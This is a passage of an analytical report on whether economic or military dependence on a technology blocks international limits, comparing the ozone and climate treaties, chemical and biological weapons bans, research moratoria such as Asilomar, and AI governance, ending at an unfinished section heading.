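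Russia had 1,796 deployed warheads and the United States had 1,770 in January 2026, according to SIPRI figures reported in LB.ua's *РФ і Китай нарощують ядерні арсенали* (2026). Both totals are above New START's limit of 1,550, but they do not show that either side broke it, because the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead however many it could carry.

Russia has about 5,420 warheads in all, the United States about 5,042 and China about 620. China rejects three-way reductions, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller. A freeze at these numbers would leave China with one warhead for every eight American ones. A freeze in 1964 would similarly have left the Soviet Union behind the United States. Limiting all three countries to China's current level would require the United States and Russia to give up almost nine-tenths of their warheads.

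## Fossil fuels and ozone: how far economic dependence blocked control

Fossil fuels show whether economic dependence can block limits on a technology when its main benefit is not a military lead. The most useful comparison is with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were once common in refrigerators and spray cans and which destroy the ozone layer that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2007) notes that CFCs and greenhouse gases both stay in the atmosphere for a very long time and that no country can solve ozone loss or climate change alone. He adds that rich countries caused most of both problems, with the United States a leading source. Yet states soon agreed to deep cuts in CFCs and have barely limited fossil fuels.

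### The Montreal and Kyoto protocols

| | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Kyoto Protocol, 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| First limits | Halve CFCs by 1998 | Rich countries cut greenhouse gases by about 5 percent on average by 2008–12 |
| Estimated cost to the United States | $21 billion | About $325 billion |
| Estimated benefit to the United States | $3,575 billion | About $12 billion |
| Substitutes | Cheap for spray cans, in development for refrigerators | More expensive than fossil fuels for most uses |
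| Producers | A small number of chemical companies | Coal, oil and gas producers in dozens of countries |
| Developing countries | Later limits, with money to help meet them | No limits |
| Trade measures | Ban on trade with non-members in CFCs and products containing them | No such ban |

Each dollar the United States spent was estimated to bring it about $170 in benefits under Montreal and about 4 cents under Kyoto. These ratios are based on figures from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for Montreal, in 1985 dollars, and from the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer for Kyoto, in 1990 dollars. Sunstein argues that this difference largely explains why the United States led the Montreal effort and rejected Kyoto, and that its choices did much to decide both outcomes.

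The exact ratios are not very reliable. The EPA counted skin cancer deaths as far ahead as 2165, and Sunstein acknowledges that it may have had an interest in making the treaty look good. A rough global estimate, based on a Canadian study, puts Montreal's benefits at only about five times its costs. Estimates for Kyoto varied too. The economist Scott Barrett judged in *Political Economy of the Kyoto Protocol* (1998) that its total benefits should exceed its costs if countries made the cuts cost-effectively. But few American politicians thought it was a good deal. In July 1997, before the Kyoto conference, the Senate voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that would exempt developing countries or seriously harm the American economy.

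In the two-state example, CFCs fit the case where h is greater than a + b, so a state does better by holding back, no matter what the other does. The EPA estimated that the United States would gain $1,373 billion even if it made the cuts on its own. American officials saw Kyoto as closer to the case where b is greater than 2h, so a state is worse off even if both hold back.

But Sunstein's figures only partly support the centrality claim. Kyoto's estimated cost was about 15 times Montreal's, but Montreal's estimated benefit was about 300 times Kyoto's. Even if the Montreal cuts had cost as much as Kyoto's, their estimated benefit would have been about 11 times their cost. The danger Americans saw in ozone loss therefore seems to have mattered at least as much as how easily they could do without CFCs.

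### How states came to need CFCs less

The United States restricted CFCs in the 1970s even though it accounted for nearly half of the world's use in the middle of the decade and an American company, DuPont, was the largest producer. This is the opposite of what a simple version of the centrality claim would predict. After two chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy ozone, American consumers cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half, and in 1978 the EPA banned CFCs in nonessential sprays. Spray cans were the main use of CFCs, but also the easiest to give up.

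European governments resisted similar rules. CFC exports earned Britain foreign currency, and its government listened closely to Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), another large producer. By the mid-1980s the United States had less to lose from a treaty than Britain did, partly because it had already restricted CFCs.

Safe substitutes for other uses came later. American producers made significant progress on them in 1986, and DuPont then supported an international freeze on CFCs. Sunstein finds DuPont's reasons unclear, but a treaty would open a world market for the substitutes and stop foreign rivals from selling CFCs. The 1987 treaty required only a 50 percent cut. Governments agreed to a full phase-out in 1990, when substitutes were closer to market and ICI also saw the commercial opportunity. Regulation therefore helped make CFCs less central, rather than merely following their decline.

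Armed forces also relied on halons, related chemicals that put out fires in tanks and aircraft. The 1987 treaty only froze halon production. Later amendments ended new production in rich countries by 1994 but let armed forces keep using recycled stocks.

### Why trade threats worked for ozone

Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, puts more weight on how negotiators designed the treaties. He argues that a climate treaty has to attract members, make them comply and require deep cuts at the same time. Nearly every country joined the 1992 Framework Convention on Climate Change, and every member complied, but it did not require anyone to cut emissions.

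The Montreal Protocol met all three conditions partly because its members threatened to stop trading CFCs, and products containing them, with countries that stayed out. They never had to carry out the threat. Rich countries also paid for developing countries to comply.

Governments would find it much harder to threaten a trade ban over fossil fuels. Almost every traded product takes energy to make, and two identical products can cause very different emissions depending on how the electricity used to make them was generated. A threat to stop trading in all of them would hardly be credible, because carrying it out would do enormous damage to the countries that made it. Economic dependence on a technology can therefore weaken enforcement as well as raise the reward for cheating.

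The European Union has tried a narrower measure, charging for the emissions from making certain imports, such as steel and cement. Chatterjee and Kung (2026) report in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* that many developing countries objected to the charge at the 2026 climate conference.

The Kyoto Protocol's penalty for exceeding an emissions limit was weak. A country that emitted 100 tonnes too much had to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period. But its limit for that period required its consent, so it could demand a generous one or refuse to take part. Canada's limit was 6 percent below its 1990 emissions, but by 2005 it was emitting 25 percent more than in 1990. It announced its withdrawal in 2011.

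Sunstein expected widespread violations of Kyoto, but every country that stayed in for all of 2008–12 complied, some by buying emissions credits from abroad. Their compliance is weak evidence that the treaty itself cut emissions much. Russian and Ukrainian industry had collapsed after 1990, and Ukraine's emissions in 2005 were about 55 percent below its limit. The financial crisis of 2008 reduced emissions elsewhere. The United States never joined, and global emissions kept rising.

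The ozone treaty has worked much better. Sunstein reported in 2007 that emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals had fallen by more than 95 percent. Every UN member state has since joined. A 2022 UN assessment projected that the ozone layer would return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica. When emissions of a banned CFC from eastern China rose after 2012, scientists detected the increase in air samples, and the emissions fell again within a few years.

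### A closer comparison

Ozone loss and climate change are different dangers, so comparing the two treaties can't isolate the effect of centrality. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs in many refrigerators and air conditioners, allow a better test. They don't deplete the ozone layer, but they trap heat, so they contribute to the same danger as carbon dioxide, and most of the damage from a state's emissions falls on others.

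Kyoto covered HFCs and carbon dioxide together. Barrett suggested in 2008 that a separate treaty modelled on Montreal might control HFCs and two other groups of industrial gases more effectively. In 2016 governments adopted this approach for HFCs by adding them to the Montreal Protocol. The resulting Kigali Amendment requires rich countries to cut their use of HFCs by 85 percent by 2036, while no treaty requires comparable cuts in carbon dioxide. The US Senate, which had opposed Kyoto unanimously, approved the amendment in 2022 by 69 votes to 27.

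This is good evidence for the moderate version of the centrality claim, because HFCs and fossil fuels pose the same danger but economies depend far less on HFCs. The comparison is imperfect because the negotiators could also build on Montreal's existing trade rules and fund, and American companies again expected to sell the replacements.

### Why fossil fuels are harder to give up

Fossil fuels supply about four-fifths of the world's energy, a share that has hardly fallen since the 1990s. Daniel Magraw (2008), a lawyer replying to Sunstein, argued that the comparison with ozone understates how many more activities cause climate change and would have to change.

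A deep limit would also destroy the value of what people already own. Coal plants last 40 or 50 years. Christophe McGlade and Paul Ekins estimated in 2015 that keeping warming below 2°C would require leaving a third of the world's oil reserves, half of its gas and more than 80 percent of its coal in the ground until at least 2050. Some governments could hardly pay their bills without these fuels. Iraq, for example, gets about nine-tenths of its revenue from oil.

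The damage from climate change is also uneven. Barrett points out that ozone loss harms every country, while gradual warming would help some and hurt others. A carbon price can lower the total cost of cutting emissions, but Peter Orszag and Terry Dinan (2008), then at the Congressional Budget Office, thought it much less likely to change how the benefits were distributed.

Even countries that expect serious harm have reason to free ride. For illustration, suppose a tonne of carbon dioxide does $100 of damage worldwide and one country suffers 2 percent of it, so that the country gains $2 by not emitting the tonne. Left to itself, it will reject any measure that costs more than $2 a tonne, although the world would benefit from measures costing up to $100. In 1988, a conference in Toronto proposed cutting global carbon dioxide emissions by 20 percent by 2005. Austria, Denmark, Italy and Luxembourg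 each promised to make that cut, but according to Barrett none of them did.

Difficulty in checking compliance explains little of this. Governments can use records of fuel purchases and use to estimate carbon dioxide emissions from energy fairly well, without inspecting secret sites.

### What the Paris Agreement requires

The Paris Agreement of 2015 avoided a fight over national limits by letting each country choose its own. Its members agreed to aim to keep warming well below 2°C and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. Every five years, each must submit a new plan for its emissions, which should go further than the last. Members must also take steps at home towards their targets and report their emissions and progress.

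Under the Paris Agreement, each government decides how much to cut emissions and how. It has no legal duty to reach its target, and the committee that reviews compliance can't punish it. The agreement doesn't mention fossil fuels. These terms attracted nearly every state, but they also mean that compliance is weak evidence of restraint.

The United States has nevertheless left the Paris Agreement twice. The United Nations' *United States of America* (2025) records that the second exit took effect on 27 January 2026, a year after the country gave notice. No other country had followed by November, the president of the 2025 climate conference said in Folha de Pernambuco's *COP30 fortaleceu multilateralismo, diz Corrêa do Lago* (2026). The United States will also leave the Framework Convention on 27 February 2027, according to a United Nations notice, *United States of America* (2026). Just Security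 notes that a later administration would have to rejoin the convention before it could rejoin Paris.

Sunstein's explanation does not easily account for these reversals. He thought American membership of Kyoto unlikely whichever party held the presidency, but the United States joined Paris under Obama, left under Trump, rejoined under Biden and left again under Trump. American dependence on fossil fuels did not rise and fall with these elections. Sunstein's argument is about perceived costs and benefits, so he could reply that Trump, who has called climate change a hoax, sees no benefit in limits. That may be right, but it would mean that party politics explains the withdrawals better than dependence does.

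### Oil and war

An American oil embargo in 1941 helped push Japan to seize the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies. After American commandos captured Venezuela's president in January 2026, Trump said he would take control of the country's oil, Scientific American (2026) reported.

Climate agreements have mostly not restricted military fuel use. At Kyoto, American officials working with the Defense Department won exemptions for fuel used in international flights and shipping and for multilateral operations under the UN Charter. Emissions from military bases and vehicles at home still counted towards a country's limit. The Paris Agreement has no such exemptions, but countries do not have to report military emissions separately, and many give few details. Two research groups, Scientists for Global Responsibility and the Conflict and Environment Observatory, estimated in 2022 that armed forces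 cause about 5.5 percent of global emissions, though poor reporting makes this figure uncertain.

These exemptions did not make it much easier to limit civilian emissions, which make up most of the total. They should have if military need were the main obstacle, so economic dependence seems to have been the larger one. The two kinds of dependence are not completely separate, though, because civilian industry also supports a war effort.

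### What cheaper substitutes changed

Barrett (2002) proposed that governments jointly fund research into technologies that cut carbon emissions, because this would not require them to enforce emission limits. Cheaper substitutes would reduce dependence on fossil fuels without states having to make a sacrifice.

National subsidies, Chinese manufacturing and growing demand have since produced much of this effect. According to the International Renewable Energy Agency, the cost of electricity fell by about 90 percent for new solar plants and about 70 percent for new onshore wind between 2010 and 2024. The cost of battery storage fell by more than 90 percent. If the centrality claim is right, international commitments should have become stronger as the alternatives became cheaper.

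Emissions have responded more clearly than commitments have. According to a United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) summary reproduced in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), solar and wind have grown faster since 2015 than even the most optimistic forecasts, while fossil fuels have grown more slowly than expected. UNEP also finds evidence that climate policies reduce emissions. Forecasts put warming this century at 3 to 3.5°C when governments adopted the Paris Agreement, and current policies now point to 2.8°C.

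However, global emissions have not clearly begun to fall. Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) reports UNEP's estimate of 58.4 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases for 2025, 0.1 billion less than in 2024. That drop is too small to show a trend, and emissions from burning fossil fuels still rose. NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026) reports that American emissions grew by 133 million tonnes, more than any other country's, partly because power companies burned more coal.

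The latest national plans would cut emissions by 11 to 15 percent between 2025 and 2035, but the path with the least overshoot of 1.5°C requires a 45 percent cut. The gap between countries' pledges and their current policies appears narrower mostly because UNEP stopped counting the American pledge.

Agreed language on fossil fuels has also weakened since 2023. At the COP28 conference in Dubai that year, governments called for "transitioning away from fossil fuels" in energy systems. The main decision at COP30 in Brazil in 2025 did not mention fossil fuels explicitly. At COP31 in Turkey in November 2026, governments could not agree on a main decision. The central dispute was whether to reaffirm the Dubai commitment, according to Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026).

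Accounts differ on who caused the collapse. The European Parliament Research Service's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026) reports that a small group of countries blocked language on fossil fuels and a larger group refused a text without it. The New Indian Express' *COP-out* (2026) names Saudi Arabia and Russia among the opponents of stronger language. Chatterjee and Kung instead blame the European Union for threatening to walk out, and report that many developing countries were willing to accept the draft. The countries were arguing over whether to repeat a sentence that set no national limits.

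Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that around 80 countries did sign a separate pledge at the conference to get 35 percent of the energy consumers use from electricity by 2035. Governments apparently find it easier to promise to expand a substitute than to cut fossil fuel use.

One reason may be that cheap solar power reduces the dependence of countries that buy fuel but not of those that sell it. DuPont and ICI could make the chemicals that replaced CFCs. Saudi Arabia can build solar plants, but it has a much smaller advantage in selling solar power than in selling oil. Because climate conferences decide by consensus, a few exporters can block a text that most countries support.

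### The shipping framework

Consensus rules are only part of the explanation. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates shipping, can settle disputes by majority vote and has still delayed action. In April 2025, its members approved a draft that would charge ships for greenhouse gas emissions above set limits. The United States then threatened sanctions and visa restrictions against supporters, and in October governments postponed adoption for a year, according to WSOC-TV's *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions* (2026). Under the ozone treaty, by contrast, governments had threatened to restrict trade with countries that refused a limit.

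On 4 December 2026, members of the UN maritime agency again postponed adopting the framework for decarbonizing ships, this time until October 2027 (Arab News' *UN maritime agency delays adopting plan to decarbonize ships*, 2026). Most members, including China and the European Union, still support the framework. But members will also consider a weaker text that leaves its targets open and lets shipping companies invest in clean projects, and perhaps earn a return, instead of paying into a fund. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) reports that ships would not have to comply until 2030.

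According to cash.ch's *Kein verschärftes Klimaschutz-Regelwerk für die Schifffahrt* (2026), German shipowners supported global climate rules for shipping because European rules already restrict them more than their competitors. DuPont wanted a broad ozone treaty for a similar reason. Regional limits can create business support for international ones, but in shipping that support has not yet been enough to overcome American and Saudi opposition.

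### The difference from an arms race

When a rival burns more coal, a state may lose some factories to countries with looser rules, but it loses little security. In the two-state example, a is therefore close to zero and most of the temptation comes from b. With a at 0, b at 5 and h at 3, restraint still requires w to be at least 0.67. Economic dependence can therefore keep limits shallow even when neither state fears the other, and reassurance between rivals would do little to deepen them.

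## Chemical and biological weapons and risky research: whether limits succeed only on what is little needed

Compared with nuclear weapons and fossil fuels, chemical and biological weapons seem to have mattered little to the states that gave them up. No economy depended on them, and many officers doubted their usefulness. Most states have joined complete bans on both. But a ban can itself make a weapon less useful, because armies stop developing weapons they don't expect to use.

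### Gas in two world wars

At the Hague conference of 1899, most of the governments present agreed not to use shells designed to spread asphyxiating gas, though no such shell existed yet. Price and Tannenwald, in *Norms and Deterrence*, a study of why states have rarely used chemical and nuclear weapons, report that delegates accepted the ban largely because they did not expect it to matter. According to Watts, the United States did not join because it was unsure what the shells would do and whether it would need them.

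The ban failed once gas became useful. In April 1915 German troops released chlorine from cylinders, which the ban on shells did not cover. Germany argued that this was no crueller than artillery. Both sides later fired gas shells, as many as 66 million by the end of the war. Gas affected more than a million soldiers. Watts notes that both sides had held back from using gas for a considerable time, probably because of the ban. They may also have needed that time to develop lethal gas.

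The Washington treaty of 1922, which set rules for submarines, also banned gas. A subcommittee of experts had unanimously recommended treating gas like any other weapon, but the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, pushed through a complete ban. Delegates again thought they were giving up little, because the clause repeated earlier bans and let their countries keep preparing for gas warfare. The treaty never took effect, but its gas clause became the basis of the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war.

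The Protocol required little of its members, who could still make and stockpile gas. The major powers also reserved the right to use it against non-members and against any enemy that used it first. Most of these powers therefore gave up only the first use of gas against other members.

In the Second World War the major navies openly broke the submarine rules, but the European powers and the United States did not use gas on the battlefield, although Japan used it repeatedly in China. This comparison supports the centrality claim, because submarines could cut off a country's supplies, while soldiers could protect themselves against gas with masks. But the risk of retaliation also differed. An army that used gas could expect gas in return, while Germany risked less by attacking merchant ships because Britain was already blockading its ports.

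### Low value or a taboo

The political scientist Richard Price argues that states have rarely used gas because of a taboo, not because it has low military value. Price and Tannenwald accept that fear of retaliation mattered in the Second World War. But they point out that the United States did not gas Japanese soldiers in the caves and tunnels of the Pacific islands, where they believe gas would have been very effective and Japan could not have retaliated. They also deny that gas was generally of little use, since armed forces often judged it favourably.

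But American troops could attack the same caves with flamethrowers, and according to Watts's survey, gas is far inferior to portable incendiary weapons because it is expensive, acts slowly, lingers and can drift back over the troops who release it. By not using gas, the United States therefore lost only what it would have added to its other weapons. That was probably still worth something, given how many Americans died taking the islands. President Roosevelt had publicly promised in 1943 not to use gas first.

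Price and Tannenwald also cite Vietnam as a war in which the United States refrained from chemical warfare even though it faced no threat of retaliation. But American troops used large amounts of tear gas, partly to drive enemy soldiers out of tunnels, and the US government maintained that the Protocol did not cover it. The United States thus refrained from using lethal gas but kept a chemical weapon it found useful.

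Their argument about preparation is more persuasive. Historians often attribute the absence of gas warfare in the Second World War partly to armies being unprepared for it. Price and Tannenwald reply that legal and moral opposition had helped to stop gas from becoming a standard weapon. Low expected value had helped states agree to the earlier bans, but if this argument is right, those bans were also part of the reason gas was less useful in 1939.

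Supporters of gas weapons also accidentally added to the stigma. After the First World War, chemical companies and military gas departments in the United States and Britain exaggerated the danger of future gas attacks to win tariffs and keep the departments open. Their campaign frightened the public and strengthened demands for a ban. This counts against a simple version of the centrality claim, because the lobby that depended on gas weapons made them easier to restrict.

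States have used gas mostly against enemies with little protection and little ability to retaliate, as Italy did in Ethiopia in 1935–36. The low-value explanation predicts this, since gas is most effective against people without masks. Price and Tannenwald explain it differently. They argue that governments treated the ban as a rule for wars between "civilised" nations, a rank Italy claimed Ethiopia did not deserve. The pattern fits both explanations, so it doesn't favour either.

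Denials are better evidence for the taboo. Iraq used gas against Iran in the 1980s but did not admit it until the last year of the war, and even then said that it supported the general ban. In BackStory's *Segment from Rules of Engagement*, Price argues that when governments refuse to admit using gas, they reinforce the idea that its use is aberrant. But a government may also lie to avoid sanctions. Its denials show that using gas is politically damaging, but they don't show that the damage is enough to stop a government that badly wants to use it.

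### Destroying the stocks

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 requires much more than the Protocol. Members may not make, keep or use chemical weapons, even in retaliation, and must destroy their stocks and the factories that made them. Many states had refused to go beyond the 1925 ban without verification, and better relations between the superpowers made verification feasible. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out routine inspections and can investigate alleged violations.

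By July 2023 members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed all 72,304 tonnes of their declared stocks, according to the OPCW (2023). The Convention has 193 members, and only four states have never joined.

The United States gave up less than the tonnage suggests. The government broadcaster VOA called the American stockpile "obsolete", and Congress had ordered most of it destroyed in 1985, eight years before the Convention. The US Army had wanted to replace it with binary weapons, which mix two less toxic chemicals in flight to form a nerve agent. Giving up binary weapons was the larger sacrifice, but the United States stopped making them in 1990, when the Cold War was ending and it needed them less.

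The OPCW's total also leaves out any stocks governments hid. Russia finished destroying its declared stocks in September 2017. Six months later, attackers in England poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal with Novichok, a nerve agent developed in the Soviet Union. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility.

In August 2013, a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. Price notes in *The World's Red Line* (2013) that it was the first major deadly chemical attack in an armed conflict in about 25 years. The United States threatened air strikes, and Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. That October, Price argued in *Taboo or Not Taboo* (2013) that the attack had strengthened the taboo against chemical weapons, partly because both sides in the war denied using them.

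That judgement now looks too optimistic. International investigators concluded that Syrian government forces later used chlorine several times and sarin again in 2017. Chlorine is a common industrial chemical, so Syria could keep a supply after giving up its declared stocks. Detecting the violations was not enough to stop them. Members of the Convention suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021, but Russia had already used its UN Security Council veto to end the investigation that assigned blame.

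### Why the United States renounced biological weapons

President Nixon renounced biological weapons on 25 November 1969 without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. *Biological warfare*, in Issues in Science and Technology, points out that he ended the US programme just as it had succeeded after 25 years of work.

Biological weapons added little to the American arsenal. The government argued publicly that they were unpredictable and that an epidemic might spread to American troops or allies. The United States already had nuclear weapons to deter attacks. Officials also worried that the American programme would encourage poorer states to develop a cheap weapon of mass killing. A ban would therefore help the United States keep its lead over countries without nuclear weapons.

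Under the same policy review, the United States kept chemical weapons for retaliation and let its troops go on using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. The government thus compared several kinds of weapons at once and gave up the kind that added least to its arsenal. In this case, low perceived value came before the ban and was a cause of it. The decision also resembles the case in the two-state example where a state does better by holding back, whatever its rival does.

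### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, reports that Britain's draft included on-site verification and a ban on research, but that the United States and the Soviet Union removed both.

The skills and equipment used to make biological weapons are also used to make vaccines and medicines, so effective inspections would have had to cover many legitimate laboratories. The United States also had little to gain from making its restraint depend on inspections, because it had already renounced the weapons.

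When governments later tried to add verification, the United States rejected a proposed method partly to protect proprietary information, according to Wasil and colleagues. The weapons were of little value to the United States, but inspectors would have visited a civilian industry that was very valuable. A valuable industry does not always prevent inspections, however. American chemical companies also had trade secrets, and they helped negotiators design the inspections for the Chemical Weapons Convention.

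### The secret Soviet programme

At the end of 1971, a few months before signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme. FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* describes it as by far the largest and most sophisticated programme of its kind. According to Leitenberg, it had 40 to 50 facilities for research, development and production. Several plants were ready to begin making thousands of tonnes of biological agents within a year of receiving orders.

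Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, examines why Moscow did the opposite of Washington. He considers the foreign threats Soviet leaders saw and how they chose weapons, but also points to a lobby of scientists. Soviet biology lagged behind the West, and biologists appealed to military needs to bring genetic engineering into the country. Some of the demand for the weapons therefore came from people who wanted the science. The extent of the lobby's influence is uncertain because the official records remain secret.

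American deception may also have encouraged the Soviet programme. After Nixon's announcement and until mid-1971, the FBI and the US Army used a double agent to tell Moscow that the United States was secretly continuing its own work. But Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet officials and scientists and concluded that the false messages did not affect the Soviet decision to violate the treaty.

Soviet leaders also accepted considerable danger to their own people. In 1937 a military researcher unknowingly infected himself with plague and travelled to Moscow, where he infected two others. All three died. The government moved his institute to an island but did not end its work. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat.

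The Soviet programme gave less military advantage than its size suggests. By 1990 it had tested 13 agents and ways of delivering them, but Soviet bombers could not reach any part of the United States except Alaska, and Leitenberg found no evidence of biological warheads for long-range missiles. Europe and China were the likely targets. *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012) reports that gaps in the programme suggest Soviet leaders disagreed about how and when to use the weapons.

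The two superpowers therefore signed the same ban for different reasons. The United States thought the weapons added little, while the Soviet Union valued them enough to cheat and faced no inspections. If the Convention had included effective inspections, the Soviet Union might have refused to sign. Wide membership in a ban is weak evidence that every member considers the weapon useless.

A defector revealed much of the Soviet biological weapons programme to Britain and the United States in 1989. American and British officials then pressed Soviet leaders as many as fifteen times to end it, without success. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed, but talks on access to Russia's military laboratories collapsed in 1996. Leitenberg wrote in 2014 that three of these laboratories were still closed to outsiders.

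### Scientists who held back

Recombinant DNA is a harder test than gas or germ weapons, because biologists expected it to be very useful. In July 1974 a group led by the American biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced this pause with rules. Researchers could resume most experiments if they used secure laboratories and weakened bacteria suited to the risk, but were to put off the most dangerous ones. The US National Institutes of Health issued similar rules in 1976 for research it funded, and relaxed them within a few years as the feared harms did not appear.

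Most of the burden fell on scientists, mainly through delays and the expense of safer laboratories. In 1978 a Harvard team trying to make human insulin in bacteria had to take its experiment to a high-security laboratory in England. The company Genentech avoided the strictest rules by building the gene from chemicals, and produced human insulin first. Its success shows that a competitor could gain an advantage without breaking the rules.

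The broad pause lasted only about seven months, and the rules that followed allowed the most valuable work to continue. Asilomar is therefore good evidence that scientists will accept a short delay to make a valuable technology safer, but weak evidence that they will give one up. Meanwhile, the Soviet weapons programme was trying to make germs more dangerous through genetic engineering. It too gained less than it had hoped, since its stockpiles in 1990 still contained no genetically modified strains.

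In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists around the world condemned the experiment, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists, including Berg, called in *Nature* for a global moratorium, perhaps for five years, on using edited embryos to start pregnancies. No global treaty followed, although dozens of countries prohibit the practice.

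Most people give up little under the bans on heritable gene editing. Couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can usually test their embryos and choose one without it, and the proposed moratorium did not cover laboratory research or the editing of patients' non-reproductive cells. The bans mainly burden the few couples who cannot have an unaffected embryo and the researchers who want to help them. He Jiankui gained no lasting advantage from creating the first gene-edited babies. But interest has since grown, and in 2025 the American start-up Preventive announced about $30 million in funding for research on embryo editing. If support for the bans weakens as editing becomes safer and more useful, they probably depended more on editing's low value and high risk than on a lasting taboo.

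Mirror-image bacteria do not exist yet. Many molecules in living things come in only one of two mirror-image forms, and a mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that such bacteria might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants and spread without natural predators. The scientists called on researchers not to create the bacteria without strong evidence that they would be safe.

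Some of these scientists had hoped to build mirror-image cells themselves, but gave up that work because they came to fear its consequences. The sacrifice is still small, because they thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away and their proposal allows research on individual mirror-image molecules, which may make longer-lasting drugs. They proposed the limit before anyone could make what it covered, as happened with gas shells in 1899. Keeping it will mean giving up more if researchers learn to build mirror bacteria and find a valuable use for them that the molecules alone can't serve.

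## How AI compares with nuclear weapons and fossil fuels

Several writers think AI will be the hardest technology to govern, but they give different reasons. In 2023 the political scientist Ian Bremmer wrote for GZERO Media that AI "may be the greatest governance challenge humanity has ever faced". He was summarising an article he had written with Mustafa Suleyman, then head of Inflection AI. They point to the speed of AI's progress, the ease of copying software, the mix of civilian and military uses, the advantage governments expect from AI, and private companies' control over it. Expected advantage is only one of the five reasons, so AI could be the hardest case even if the centrality claim is wrong.

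Amodei, who runs a company that sells AI, argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that stopping or even substantially slowing AI is "fundamentally untenable". If every company in the democracies stopped, he writes, authoritarian states would carry on. He sees no way to persuade them to stop, given AI's economic and military value and the lack of any means of enforcement. His argument therefore depends on weak enforcement as well as on AI's value. By September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he was calling for industry coordination and global cooperation on the pace of development.

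Others think the comparison with an arms race is misleading. Bennett School's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026) objects that the comparison treats a broad source of economic growth as a contest that only one side can win. Hatz finds that scholars tend to agree that the comparison is misleading for AI as a whole, though not for its military uses. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that talk of a race has reduced ambitious proposals to minimal pledges. If so, the belief that nobody can govern AI is partly self-fulfilling.

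### The eight-dimension comparison

*The Tragedy of Productivity*, a preliminary working paper that the consultant Ali Dasdan finished in December 2025, makes a more systematic case. Dasdan compares AI with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons on eight dimensions and finds that AI has the least favourable conditions on all of them. The table's last column gives an assessment of the basis for each verdict on AI.

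| Dimension | Chemical and biological weapons | Nuclear weapons | AI | Basis for the verdict on AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic value | Limited, military only | High, military only | Extreme, military and economic | Judgement, from a list of uses |
| Separating civilian from military use | Partly possible | Possible, by enrichment level | Impossible | Mostly judgement |
| Verification | Visible facilities | Visible materials | Invisible software | Evidence that software is easy to copy, judgement that checks cannot work |
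| Cost to reputation | High | High | Low, because AI brings prestige | Judgement |
| Barriers to entry | Moderate | Very high | Low | Some evidence on costs |
| Substitutes | Conventional weapons | Conventional weapons | None | Judgement |
| Time to act | Decades | Decades | Years | Dates and a survey |
| Overlap of economic and military aims | None | None | Complete | Evidence of overlap, judgement that it is complete |

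These eight pieces of evidence are not independent, because AI's combination of economic and military uses counts against it under strategic value, separability and overlap, and also makes verification harder. Dasdan calls this combination the decisive barrier. The evidence for the combination is good, but much of the comparison depends on it.

Some of the other verdicts are doubtful. Biological weapons plants were not very visible, as the secret Soviet programme showed. The claim that AI has no substitutes seems to be about the future, because people and older software can still do most of what AI does now, though often more slowly or expensively.

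Dasdan's own dates also support the verdict less than they seem to. He counts 26 years from 1942 to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. He dates modern AI from about 2012 and cites a 2018 survey that gave even odds of human-level AI within roughly two decades, which would also give governments about 26 years. The verdict may still be right, because some later forecasts are shorter. In July 2026, forecasters on the website Metaculus expected the first general AI system in October 2032.

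Another problem is that Dasdan compares AI only with weapons whose control he considers a success. Because he leaves out failures such as the submarine rules, the comparison cannot show which of the eight dimensions prevents agreement.

Dasdan's separate index gives a score of 3,981 to future AI systems that approach or exceed human ability, and 1,000 each to nuclear weapons and climate change. The AI score is about four times as high, although the abstract describes the gap as "orders-of-magnitude". He puts today's AI at about 1,000, level with the other two, though his formula gives 1,585.

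He also offers the war in Ukraine as a test. Both sides went from using dozens of drones to thousands a month within two years, despite earlier international talks on weapons rules. But Russia and Ukraine were at war and had no agreement to limit drones, so this is weak evidence about what rivals at peace can agree to. Dasdan does name results that would refute him, such as a verified voluntary pause of at least 12 months by the major developers.

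### How central AI is now

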